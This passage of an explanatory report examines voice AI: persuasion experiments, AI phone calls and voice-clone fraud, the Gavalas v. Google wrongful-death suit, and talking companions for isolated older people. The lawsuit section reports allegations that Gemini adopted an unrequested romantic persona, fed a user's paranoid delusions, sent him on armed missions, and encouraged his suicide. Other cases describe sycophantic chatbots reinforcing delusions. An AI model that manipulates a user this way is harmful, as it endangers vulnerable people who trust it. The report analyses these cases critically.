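| Slowed-down AI | 55 | 92 seconds | about 12 | 4.2 points less |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | about 5 | 4.1 points less |

The slowed-down AI lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. It seemed more human to them than the unrestricted AI but persuaded them less. This counts against the idea that seeming human is enough to make an AI more persuasive, although slow typing is a very different cue from an expressive voice.

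The number of claims doesn't fully explain the results. The coached debaters matched the slowed-down AI with fewer than half as many claims, based on the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, after coaching. Slowing the AI down changed both the length and the delay of its messages, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The other half of the argument, that an AI makes fewer claims in speech than in text, is plausible but less well tested. Reading a 294-word reply aloud at 150 words a minute would take about two minutes, and many listeners would interrupt before the end. In the conversations about feminism, the AI and the participant together spoke about 1,310 words in ten minutes. The unrestricted AI in the typed experiments wrote about 1,900 words by itself, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes.

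But a spoken AI can say more than the slowed-down one, which wrote only about 350 words per conversation. If GPT-4o spoke half of the words in the conversations about feminism, it said about 650. If more words generally mean more claims, an AI should lose less by speaking than the 4.2 points it lost when the researchers slowed it down.

*Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent. The spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than the typed ones, but the students who spoke explored a wider range of ideas. The wordiness and repetition suggest that the spoken debates contained fewer claims for the same number of words. Counting checkable claims in matched spoken and typed conversations would test this better than counting words.

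Speech is also harder to check than text. This could make speech less persuasive, because listeners who lose track miss part of the argument. It could equally make speech more persuasive, because listeners have less time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that their AI's long, rapid messages may have left readers less time to think of objections too.

Their readers were also poor at spotting false claims. Participants' belief that a persuader had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to how many of its claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05). If people rarely catch errors in text, hearing claims instead of reading them may not make people much easier to mislead during the conversation. A written record would still let them check the claims later.

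### Comparing voice with text

Frantzi and colleagues describe evidence comparing the persuasiveness of spoken and typed AI as sparse. A direct comparison would randomly assign people to hear or read the same AI. In a related experiment, *Future You* (2025), people talked to an AI simulation of their older selves through text, voice or an on-screen avatar, and all three formats had equivalent psychological effects. This is relevant to whether voice makes an AI more influential in general, but the simulation was meant to help people feel connected to their future selves, not to persuade them.

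The formats did change what people talked about. More than half of the text conversations concerned careers and business, while voice and avatar conversations turned more often to family and the user's life as a whole. If speech leads people to raise more personal subjects, a difference in persuasion between natural conversations could come from the subject instead of the sound of the voice. Researchers could fix the topic and the AI's words to isolate the effect of the voice, but they would then miss any effect that voice has by changing the conversation.

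### AI phone calls

Campaigns have used conversational AI callers since at least 2023. In December of that year, Reuters reported that an AI system called Ashley had phoned thousands of voters in Pennsylvania for Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress. Ashley could answer questions instead of just playing a recording, and the campaign deliberately gave it a robotic voice. The number of calls shows that the method can reach many people, but it doesn't measure whether the calls change votes.

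The best evidence on effects outside the laboratory comes from a study that did not use phone calls. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports on 4,423 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota who were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week on an AI platform. The hidden persuasion made little difference to their political views.

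Large effects measured right after a conversation can also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their 2026 experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign that calls a voter once, months before an election, may gain very little.

Cost may matter more to campaigns than the size of the effect. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments in which researchers estimated that persuasion by chatbot costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but the traditional methods were still easier to use on a large scale.

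An effect that lasts ten minutes may be enough for sales and fundraising. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children after a typed conversation. Compared with a control group, people gave about 21 pence more after chatting with the AI and 7 pence more after chatting with a professional canvasser. The canvassers had to type, so they couldn't use their voice and manner as they would with a donor in person or on the phone. A spoken version of the experiment would be a fairer comparison and more relevant to companies considering replacing their callers.

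Fraud can also succeed even if the victim is persuaded only briefly. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Criminals use similar imitations on older people, for example by posing as a grandchild who urgently needs money. Unlike a recording, a conversational system could answer the victim's questions. Criminals would also no longer be limited by the number of people available to make the calls.

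The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 147,000 complaints from people over 60 in 2024, with reported losses of nearly $4.9 billion. These figures cover many kinds of fraud, including schemes with no phone call and no AI, so they don't show how much of the fraud involved AI. They also leave out victims who never complained.

The persuasion experiments are a poor guide to how vulnerable older people are to calls that imitate a relative's voice. Frantzi and colleagues found no significant difference by age among participants aged 19 to 80. But their participants had volunteered, knew they were in a study and had nothing to lose by changing their minds about feminism. Someone who believes a grandchild is in trouble has to decide quickly, while frightened, whether to trust a familiar voice.

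## Gavalas v. Google: a death after weeks of spoken conversation

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025. For about seven weeks he had often talked with Google's chatbot, Gemini, through its voice feature, Gemini Live. On 4 March 2026 his father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet. He alleges that Gemini drew his son into a delusion and then encouraged him to kill himself.

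Gavalas used Gemini for weeks while his marriage was ending, whereas the persuasion experiments mostly lasted minutes and involved people with little at stake. But the complaint gives one side's account of one person, and several things in the product and in his life changed at about the same time.

### The complaint's account

The 42-page complaint has case number 5:26-cv-01849-VKD in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*. It quotes only excerpts from the conversations. These can be partly checked, because Joel Gavalas found chat logs on his son's computer that filled 2,000 printed pages, and a Wall Street Journal columnist has reviewed transcripts (Jargon, 2026, *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*).

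Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for everyday tasks such as shopping and planning trips. He first used Gemini Live on 12 August, according to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, which summarises the complaint. That night he told Gemini it was "kind of creepy" and "way too real". The next day, Google introduced a feature that let Gemini remember past conversations. Two days later, Gavalas upgraded to a $250-a-month subscription to use a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

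Joel Gavalas alleges that the chatbot then adopted a persona his son hadn't asked for and began talking as if the two were in love. Jonathan named it Xia. Its messages called him "my king" and, by September, its husband. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026), a Time magazine article, reports that when Jonathan asked in August whether this was role play, Gemini allegedly said it was not and called his question a "classic dissociation response".

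According to the complaint, Gemini's messages moved from romance to conspiracy, telling Gavalas that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. When he sent a photo of a car's number plate, the chatbot claimed to have traced it to the people following him. It also sent him on "missions" to obtain a body for it. On 29 September he drove, armed, to a storage site near Miami's airport to intercept a truck supposedly carrying a humanoid robot. Gemini had told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" and leave no witnesses. No truck came. On 1 October he went back for a medical mannequin, but the door code from Gemini didn't work.

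The robot and the mannequin were apparently made up, but the addresses were real. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Jargon that the real addresses strengthened Gavalas's belief, since finding an empty lot might have made him suspicious.

After the failed missions, Gemini allegedly presented death as the only way for it and Gavalas to be together. Gavalas said several times that he was afraid of dying and worried about what it would do to his family. His father alleges that the chatbot kept encouraging Gavalas until his death.

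### The 38 flags and Google's reply

Gavalas's account allegedly set off 38 "sensitive query" flags inside Google over five weeks. His father, Joel Gavalas, alleges that Google never restricted the account, even after his son uploaded photos of weapons and a video of himself crying and saying he loved the chatbot.

This may be the most damaging allegation for Google, because it suggests that the company's own software had detected signs of trouble. But it's hard to interpret without knowing what triggers a flag. Chow reports that the flagged messages concerned self-harm and violence. A sensitive enough filter would also flag a crime novelist or a nurse asking about overdoses. If only a handful of users reach 38 flags in five weeks, Google could have had a person look at each account, but we can infer much less about Gavalas from the number if hundreds of thousands do.

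The complaint, as quoted in Fortune (2026), also alleges that "no self-harm detection was triggered", which seems inconsistent with the 38 flags. Both could be true if the flags only recorded messages and a separate system decided whether to act on them, but that is a guess about how Google's software works.

Google replied that it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, and that its models usually handle such conversations well but are "not perfect". It said Gemini had made clear that it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline "many times". It also described the conversations as a lengthy fantasy role play.

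The transcripts partly support Google. Jargon found that Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a large language model engaged in fictional role play, and at other times tried to end the conversation. In their last conversation, it told him a couple of times to seek help and directed him to a suicide hotline. (In the United States, people can reach the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline by calling or texting 988.) The complaint's claim that there were "no safeguards at all" seems too strong.

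But the story resumed after each reminder, and on the day he died Gemini also wrote to him about "the finish line". A hotline number does little good if the same chatbot then undermines it. Repeated referrals may count against Google, because they suggest that the system detected a crisis but continued the conversation. OpenAI's later voice system, GPT-Live, has separate software that can end a call in higher-risk cases, but its reliability is unknown.

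Google's statement also linked to an evaluation in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical test on self-harm. Gavalas used an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the result can't show how safe that model was in 2025. Joseph Miller, director of the campaign group PauseAI UK, told Chow that Google's safety framework for Gemini 2.5 didn't cover manipulation or psychosis.

### Affective dialog

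The case's closest connection to speech is "affective dialog", a feature that detects emotion in a user's voice and responds in kind. It needs a speech-to-speech model, because the transcript in a chained system leaves out the user's tone.

For example, a user might say, "There's a car outside again." An offhand reply would suit him if he sounds bored, but if he is whispering and short of breath, a system with affective dialog might lower its voice and slow down. That would be considerate to someone who is just nervous, but someone with a paranoid delusion might take the hushed voice as a sign that the danger was real, even if the words were harmless. A steady, matter-of-fact voice might reassure the same person. Much therefore depends on whether the system mirrors the user's emotion or calms it.

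Nobody can tell from the published excerpts which of these Gemini did, because the excerpts contain only words.

Speech models struggled with this task in a 2025 benchmark. In a September 2026 test, the user's tone alone shifted safety scores by 4.5 points. If each point represents one reply in a hundred, tone would change the outcome of about nine replies in a conversation with 200 risky moments. That effect is modest, but a few replies could matter a great deal to someone in Gavalas's state.

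Weak emotion recognition could help either side in the lawsuit. Google could argue that a feature that worked poorly probably didn't draw anyone into a delusion. Joel Gavalas's lawyers could argue that Google sold a product it said could detect distress, and that the product then failed to act on it. Neither result shows how well Gemini Live recognized emotion in Jonathan Gavalas's voice.

It is also unclear when Gavalas first had emotion detection. The Miami Herald describes it as part of Gemini Live, which he started using on 12 August, but Jargon describes it as a feature of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which he got about three days later. If Jargon is right, Gavalas found Gemini "way too real" before it could respond to his tone, so the voice alone, or the speed of the replies, must have been enough to give that impression.

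### Three changes in three days

Voice, memory and the new model arrived so close together that the timing can't separate their effects. Accounts from the family's side emphasize different changes. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports the family's claim that the chatbot's tone shifted after Gavalas started using Gemini Live. In the Miami Herald's summary, the unrequested persona appeared after he upgraded to the new model. *Florida family sues Google after AI chatbot allegedly coached suicide* quotes Edelson as saying the chats "went haywire" exactly when Gemini gained persistent memory and more sophisticated dialogue.

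Each change could have contributed, and the combination may have been dangerous even if no single change was. A voice might have made the character seem present, memory would have let the story continue from one day to the next, and a stronger model could have produced a more convincing plot.

Memory is a particularly strong rival explanation. Without it, a new conversation would normally start with no record of Xia, the agents or the missions, and Gavalas would have had to retell the story. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy group, told Chow that memory could have been a factor, and that a chatbot's guardrails seem to become more fragile as conversations grow longer.

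Gavalas was also going through a divorce, had stopped paying the mortgage and faced a domestic violence charge, to which he had pleaded not guilty. On 19 September, ten days before the first mission, police cited him for driving with an expired licence. This broke the terms of an agreement under which prosecutors would have dropped the charge, and he had to appear in court the following month. Edelson says that Gavalas had no history of mental illness and that the divorce was one reason he started having more intimate conversations with Gemini. These troubles could have made him more vulnerable to a chatbot's influence, but they could also have led to a crisis even if he had never used one.

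Gavalas's attachment to the chatbot may also have partly caused his heavier use and new subscription, rather than resulted from them. A man who pays $250 a month after three days of talking to a chatbot may already have been strongly drawn to it.

### How much voice may have mattered

The best argument that voice mattered is the order of events on the first night. Gavalas called Gemini "way too real" before the memory feature arrived and before he had the stronger model, so neither can explain his reaction. His reaction also fits the finding that people who hear a script read expressively are more likely to think a human wrote it. But finding a chatbot creepy is different from falling in love with it, and many people have probably had a similar reaction when they first heard one talk and come to no harm.

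Voice could also have done harm by keeping him talking. Google has said that people have longer conversations with Gemini when they speak, according to Jargon. In the four-week trial of ChatGPT, people assigned to an engaging voice used it for 42 per cent longer than those assigned to text. If guardrails weaken in long conversations, as Bogen suggests, voice would raise the risk by making conversations longer, even if its sound had no other effect. The argument's weakness is that it combines different kinds of evidence about different products.

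Speech may also weaken reminders. A written message that Gemini is a language model stays on the screen, where the user can scroll back to it, but a spoken one lasts a few seconds and would have come in Xia's own voice. Researchers in Germany and Denmark make a broader version of this argument in a paper that Jargon cites. They hypothesise, without having measured the effect, that moving from text to voice "may further blur perceptual boundaries" between people and chatbots and make psychological harm worse.

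The best argument against a special role for voice is that relatives have alleged similar deaths after text-only use. The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* describes several cases that partly resemble this one. Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, named ChatGPT "Bobby" and came to believe that his mother was part of a conspiracy, a belief that the chatbot reinforced. He killed her and then himself. A 14-year-old in Florida died after using a Character.AI chatbot that, according to his mother's lawsuit, had posed as a romantic partner. Thongbue Wongbandue, a retiree with cognitive impairments, set out to meet a Meta chatbot that had given him an address over Facebook Messenger, and died after a fall on the way. These accounts include romance, paranoia and a real address, and nothing in them suggests that a voice was needed to produce any of these.

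Lawyers in other suits also focus on different features. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. According to The National Law Review, the plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" for reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts. In November, the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google over the AI tools in its search engine, which she had used on a school laptop. They allege that she fell into a crisis and planned her suicide with the tools' help before her father intervened. BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) does not mention voice. Google said it was reviewing the claims.

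If the allegations are true, these cases are good evidence that a chatbot can become part of a delusion or a suicidal crisis without a voice. They can't show that voice made no difference to Gavalas. Counting lawsuits also can't establish whether talking is riskier than typing, because most people may type to chatbots. If they do, most cases would involve typing even if talking were more dangerous per user.

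The published accounts don't establish how much of the conversation was spoken. Chow reports that Gavalas "often" spoke aloud, but Chow and the Miami Herald both use the word "wrote" for messages in the final exchanges. They may be loosely describing a transcript, or Gavalas may have been typing by then. If the most dangerous conversations were typed, the case for a direct effect of tone of voice would be much weaker, although voice could still have helped to form the bond.

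### Evidence that would single out voice

The easiest evidence to gather is probably already on Google's servers. Account records could show which messages Gavalas spoke and which he typed, which model produced each reply, and when each feature was active. Investigators could then check whether the romantic persona appeared between 12 and 13 August, when he had voice but not yet the new memory. They could also compare spoken and typed sessions from the same week, but that comparison would still be flawed because he may have chosen to speak when he was most upset.

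The transcripts don't convey tone of voice. If Google kept recordings, a listener could judge from them whether Gemini's voice grew more urgent as his did or stayed calm.

Google could also replay the conversations. Engineers would restore the old model, give it the same history, and generate many replies with voice and memory switched on or off in every combination. Testing two models this way would give eight versions. If versions given his audio went along with the delusion more often than versions given the same words as text, affective dialog would be a likely reason. This would test Gemini's behaviour but not Gavalas's, since his recorded words would stay the same whatever Gemini replied.

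To measure the effect of voice on people, researchers would need to compare groups of users. Deaths are too rare for an ordinary trial. If voice doubled the yearly risk of a death from one to two in 100,000 users, a trial would need roughly 2.4 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. It would also be unethical to run a trial that relied on counting deaths. Companies could instead study earlier warning signs, such as safety flags or replies that endorse a delusion.

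Companies often release features to some users before others, which can create a natural experiment. If Google had given affective dialog to a random half of Gemini Live's users for a month, it could compare how often each half set off flags. Both halves would have chosen voice, so the usual differences between people who talk and people who type wouldn't distort the comparison. The comparison would isolate the effect of responding to emotion, but not the effect of voice as a whole.

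### The arguments in court

Joel Gavalas's lawyers object to Gemini's whole design, so he probably doesn't have to prove that voice in particular caused his son's death. They allege that Google prioritized following instructions and staying in character over safety, and failed to warn users of the dangers. Gavalas is asking for a jury trial and damages.

In mid-May 2026, Google asked the judge to dismiss the case. At this stage a court generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so denying Google's request wouldn't mean that the allegations were correct. Google argued that the complaint describes design choices but is really about the chatbot's words, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). Product liability law developed for physical goods, and Google says applying it to ideas raises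 difficult questions under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

The plaintiffs answered in June that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", and that a company can't escape responsibility for a dangerous product just because the product imitates human language, according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). Google replied in July that the plaintiffs can't base a tort claim (a civil claim for harm) on the words and ideas people exchange with a general-purpose AI model, or on editorial judgements about when Gemini should refuse to respond. It separately argued that the First Amendment protects more than speakers, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026).

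Affective dialog could help the plaintiffs in this dispute, because a feature that measures the user's emotion and adjusts the delivery looks more like a design choice than a particular sentence does. But the alleged harm came largely through sentences about agents, missions and life after death. Google could also argue that tone of voice is a form of expression, as it is for an actor.

The court has little precedent to follow. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told the Miami Herald that no common-law rulings set out how chatbot developers should design their products or respond to problematic exchanges. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the suit over the 14-year-old's death. According to Reuters' *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025), she found that the defendants, Character.AI and Google, had not shown at that early stage that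 free-speech protections barred the suit. Her decision doesn't bind the court in California, and Character.AI later settled with the family before a verdict.

There appears to be no reported ruling on Google's motion as of early December 2026. If the judge allows the case to proceed, the family's lawyers could demand Google's internal records, including those behind the 38 flags.

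## Voice companions for older people who live alone

Joel Gavalas blames a talking chatbot for his son's death, but public agencies are giving talking machines to isolated older people to try to make them less lonely. Some US states subsidise companion robots through public health-care programmes, as Sweatman reports in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (2026). The evidence that these devices reduce loneliness is weaker than their publicity suggests, mainly because few studies have compared users with similar people who didn't have one.

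### How ElliQ starts a conversation

ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, looks like a small table lamp next to a tablet. Its head turns towards the user and lights up when they talk. Unlike Alexa, ElliQ starts conversations several times a day. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, including the company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, explain how this works in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (2024).

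ElliQ senses its surroundings through a camera and a microphone. An algorithm determines whether it speaks and what it suggests, based on the person's habits and interests, their responses to earlier suggestions, the time of day and an automatic estimate of their mood. In the morning, ElliQ might ask how someone slept, then suggest a breathing exercise or a video call.

A voice companion that starts conversations could suit people who have become withdrawn and wouldn't think of talking to a device. In Intuition Robotics' own survey, the *2022 ElliQ Impact Report*, users ranked the behaviours that made ElliQ feel like company, placing its asking about them first and its listening when they needed to talk sixth. But Broadbent and colleagues report that the prompts surprised or annoyed some users. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation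 models* cites other studies in which older people found such robots intrusive, patronising or a threat to their independence.

Broadbent and colleagues also suggest judging a user's "trust" in ElliQ by how often, how consistently, how deeply and in how many ways they use it. Someone emotionally dependent on the robot would probably score very high on these measures.

### New York's 95 per cent

In May 2022, New York State's Office for the Aging announced that it would give more than 800 ElliQ robots to older residents for free. Case managers chose the recipients by screening their clients for isolation, according to Newsday. In August 2023, the office reported that the robot had reduced loneliness by 95 per cent and that people used it more than 30 times a day, six days a week, according to the Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly*.

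According to an official cited in Fortune (2023), 95 per cent of users reported a reduction in loneliness, which could include people who felt only slightly less lonely. This is more plausible than a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness itself, which would mean that loneliness had almost disappeared.

The figure comes from 107 people who had owned the robot for at least 30 days, according to Broadbent and colleagues, and there was no comparison group. Case managers had picked people who were isolated at the time, and some of these people would probably have felt better a few months later anyway. One recipient, whose husband of 65 years had died, told Fortune that she wondered whether she could have got through the following months without ElliQ. The robot may have helped her, but grief also often eases with time, and only a comparison group can show how much of the improvement comes from the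 robot.

Another weakness is that Broadbent and colleagues had ElliQ itself present the survey. People may be reluctant to tell a friendly machine that it hasn't helped.

A wider survey covered programmes across the United States and Canada. Of 278 users of the ElliQ robot, 173 replied, and 80 per cent of those said they felt less lonely with it there. The people who replied had used ElliQ on more days than those who didn't. If none of the users who didn't reply had benefited, the share would fall to about 50 per cent of all 278. Broadbent and colleagues call for randomised trials.

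### Trials with a comparison group

The clearest positive result comes from Murayama and Takase's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (2025). They recruited lonely people living alone in and around Tokyo, with an average age of 82, and randomly assigned half of them to keep a small talking robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, the average score fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.4 to 5.9 points, so the true effect could be tiny or fairly large.

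However, people wrote the robot's side of the conversation. Participants left spoken messages, trained operators wrote sympathetic replies at any hour, and the robot read them aloud. The trial therefore shows that regular contact with attentive strangers can reduce loneliness, even through a robot's voice, but it did not test whether an AI system can do the same.

The control group later used the robot for four weeks too. Murayama and Takase (2026), in *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, pooled both groups and found that people with the least social contact improved most, which they describe as a hypothesis for future trials. Their published averages imply that the control group's loneliness fell by only about 1.5 points, but their adjusted analysis reports a bigger improvement in that group than in the group that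 used the robot first. They found this bigger improvement hard to explain.

Landucci, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Using Smart Displays to Implement an eHealth System for Older Adults*, came closer to comparing voice with text. They gave people with chronic pain a health programme on either a voice-controlled display or a touchscreen laptop, while a third group received only usual care. About 60 per cent of the participants lived alone. The groups did not differ significantly in pain or psychosocial quality of life. People with the laptop used the programme more often and liked it better than people with the display did.

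That is evidence against the assumption that older people always do better with voice, but the researchers chose the display in 2020, years before today's conversational systems. Users had to remember set commands, and its dictation could handle only one sentence at a time.

A South Korean trial should provide more relevant evidence. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (ISRCTN, 2025), a trial registry entry by researchers at Seoul National University, describes calls in which a language model asks about matters such as meals, sleep and mood. The comparison group continues to receive the usual home visits and check-up calls from care staff. The trial was due to end in March 2026, and the researchers plan to publish by March 2027.

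Reviews of earlier studies can't settle the question. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, found that loneliness fell by about a third of a standard deviation on average. But they had to compare people before and after using a device, because so few studies had usable control groups. Only one of their 17 studies used a large language model. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (2026) pooled three randomised trials with 190 people in total and found no significant effect. Its confidence interval included both a very large benefit and a serious harm.

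The evidence for calls from people is stronger. In a 2020 trial described by the American Medical Association, 16 callers aged 17 to 23 received brief training in empathetic conversation and rang homebound older people in Texas. Loneliness fell within four weeks. *Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being* reports a trial in Hong Kong in which retired volunteers telephoned lonely older people who lived alone. Calls that taught mindfulness or encouraged people to plan rewarding activities reduced loneliness more than simple befriending calls did, and the difference remained after 12 months. If the same holds for voice companions, teaching mindfulness or encouraging people to plan activities may help more than pleasant conversation.

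| Trial | Participants | Length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with human operators, Murayama and Takase | 73 | 4 weeks | no robot | loneliness fell 3.1 points more |
| Health programme by voice or laptop, Landucci and colleagues | 269 | 8 months | usual care | no significant difference |
| Language-model phone calls, ISRCTN | 400 | 12 weeks | usual care | not yet published |
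| Structured calls from volunteers, Hong Kong | 1,151 | 12-month follow-up | befriending calls | less loneliness |

### Smart speakers at home

Ordinary smart speakers cost less than a companion robot. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study in which Valerie Jones of the University of Nebraska–Lincoln gave Amazon Echo devices to 34 people over 50 who lived alone. Participants were supposed to use the devices for at least half an hour a day. Judging by the averages in *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, their loneliness fell by about a third of a standard deviation over three months.

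Every participant had an Echo, so the study can't show that the device caused the drop in loneliness. But loneliness fell more among people whose Echo had a screen than among those whose Echo didn't. One participant, a man in his sixties with mild cognitive impairment, used his to video-call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time. The screen may have helped mostly by putting people in touch with their families.

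A larger study spent two months following 291 older people who lived alone. Frequent users of a smart speaker became less lonely, according to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026). But Landucci and colleagues note that the lonelier participants had used the speaker more from the start, and people with high loneliness scores tend to score closer to the average later, whatever they do.

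Older people's use of smart speakers changes after the first weeks. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (Rahman, Nasri and colleagues, 2026) reviews longer studies in which some older people kept using their speakers, others used them little or gradually stopped, and a few increased their use only later. In a 2019 study, Alisha Pradhan and colleagues placed Echo speakers in older people's homes and explored how the same person may describe a voice assistant as a tool at one moment and as company at another.

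### When typing and reading are difficult

Some older people can use a machine only by speaking to it. Landucci and colleagues note that poor sight makes text hard to read, tremor and arthritis make typing difficult, and people with limited mobility may struggle to reach a computer. Speech can also work when someone has fallen. When the widow interviewed by Fortune fell in her TV room and called out, ElliQ picked up her voice and rang her neighbour, then her daughter.

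Age can make speech harder to use as well. Older voices are often quieter, slower and less clear, which leads to recognition errors, and hearing loss makes the replies hard to follow. One person left the Japanese robot trial because of a hearing problem.

Older people also tend to pause for longer as they speak, so Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the speech-to-speech assistant in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* wait for three seconds of silence before replying. Someone who has finished talking therefore waits about 14 times as long as the usual gap between human speakers. Eighty older adults held 473 conversations with the assistant over three days and generally found it easy to use. The study didn't test whether the assistant improved their health.

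### Users with dementia

Researchers have largely tested voice companions on people without cognitive impairment. Satake and colleagues reviewed only studies of such people, and the Japanese trial excluded anyone with an impairment. Agencies are less selective about who receives them. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes a widow with early-onset Alzheimer's disease who received her ElliQ through the Maryland Commission on Aging. She uses it for audiobooks, exercise routines and virtual travel, among other things.

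*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes one of the few tests with this group. Eight people with early dementia used an AI companion called MindTalker for about a month. They enjoyed its novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful conversation, and they stressed that nothing could replace human contact.

Someone with dementia may understand that the voice belongs to a machine and forget it a few days later. A familiar voice would make them more likely to mistake the machine for a person. *Wellness Calls for Older Adults Using Cloned Familiar Voices* (Noufi and Ravi, 2026) tested weekly AI calls that imitated someone the participant knew. Loneliness didn't change significantly, and participants were uneasy about whose voice it was. A person with a failing memory might not feel that unease and might believe that her daughter had called. Fraudsters exploit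 the same confusion when they imitate a grandchild.

### Pressure to accept a substitute for visits

Companies present these services as an addition to human contact. In GamesBeat's *Joy Calls launches nationwide as AI phone companion for seniors*, the chief executive behind Joy Calls says it "isn't meant to replace" calls or visits from relatives. The same announcement recommends the service to "families juggling too much". A son who knows that his mother gets a cheerful call every morning may well ring her less often without intending to.

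Care providers have a financial reason to rely more on voice companions. WAMC (2023) reported that the head of New York's programme said ElliQ was cost-effective compared with other ways of helping older people. Someone who depends on an agency for meals or home help may find it hard to refuse its robot or say they would prefer a visitor.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. Satake and colleagues found no study that had used a validated measure of social isolation. Murayama and Takase did ask how often people met or telephoned friends and relatives, and found no significant effect, but four weeks is too short for a family's habits to change much. In the survey of ElliQ users, 56 per cent said the robot helped them connect with other people.

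Developers can also design a system to encourage family contact. In *Dialogue Agents that Share Family Information to Strengthen Grandparent–Grandchild Relationships*, Mitsuno, Ban and colleagues (2026) tested a text chatbot that talked separately to 52 grandparents and their grandchildren for ten days. It passed on everyday news between them, for example that a grandchild had studied with a friend in a café. The results suggest that this strengthened their sense of connection. A voice companion could do the same, provided both sides were happy for it to repeat what they said.

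### When the service ends

In June 2023, Google withdrew the voice function that Landucci and colleagues' pain-management course relied on. The researchers had to stop recruiting early, and eight participants lost access between two weeks and two months ahead of schedule. Losing a companion after years of daily conversation would probably be much harder than losing a course.

The trials provide little evidence about that loss. In Japan, participants filled in the last questionnaire when staff came to collect the robot, which was too early to show whether they missed it. A companion can also change while it is still in the home. Intuition Robotics, for example, updates ElliQ's software every three to four weeks.

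When the owner of a companion robot dies, the robot may still hold private things the owner told it. Sweatman reports that Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is asking older people what should then happen to the robot and its data. Rahman and colleagues found the same concern when 20 older adults tried MeBo, a voice companion that collects their memories.

### Detecting loneliness from speech

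A device that talks to someone every day could notice that the person is becoming lonelier. In *Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults* (September 2026), Khandode, Kosuri and colleagues tested how well software can do this, using 1,465 recorded telephone interviews with 310 residents of subsidised housing for older people in the United States. Housing staff had asked each person an open question, such as one about a hobby, and then three standard questions that gave a loneliness score from 0 to 12. The researchers removed words that might give away the score, such as "agree", and tested the software only on people whose interviews it hadn't learned from.

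| Information used | Correlation with loneliness score |
|---|---|
| Words | 0.283 |
| Sound of the voice | 0.195 |
| Both | 0.298 |

With a correlation of 0.298, the predictions account for about 9 per cent of the variation in loneliness. If a service flagged the fifth of its users with the highest predicted scores, about one in three of them would be among the loneliest fifth, compared with one in five if it picked users at random. This is a rough estimate that assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

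The sound of the voice added almost nothing to the words in predicting loneliness, so a speech-to-speech model may have only a small advantage over one that reads a transcript. Lonelier people tended to have sharper tones, while a monotone was associated with less loneliness, so a relative who listens for a flat, weary voice could easily be misled. The predictions were less accurate for Black participants (0.219) than for white ones (0.343).

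Khandode and colleagues say that such software might prompt a follow-up but should not be the sole basis for concluding that someone is lonely. Even a weak signal could be useful if a social worker then phoned the person. It could also help a company identify the customers most likely to pay for more companionship. People in Viranda and colleagues' study were generally more comfortable letting the assistant use their data than sharing it with clinicians or relatives. In one case that AARP describes, a user kept saying that she felt unwell, ElliQ asked for permission to tell her emergency contact, and she went to hospital.

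### Is the companionship deceptive?

In one of Intuition Robotics' videos, a user called Solveig thanks the robot ElliQ for being a friend. It replies, "Thank you for being my friend too." Solveig says that ElliQ knows when its owner is sad, and calls this "empathy."

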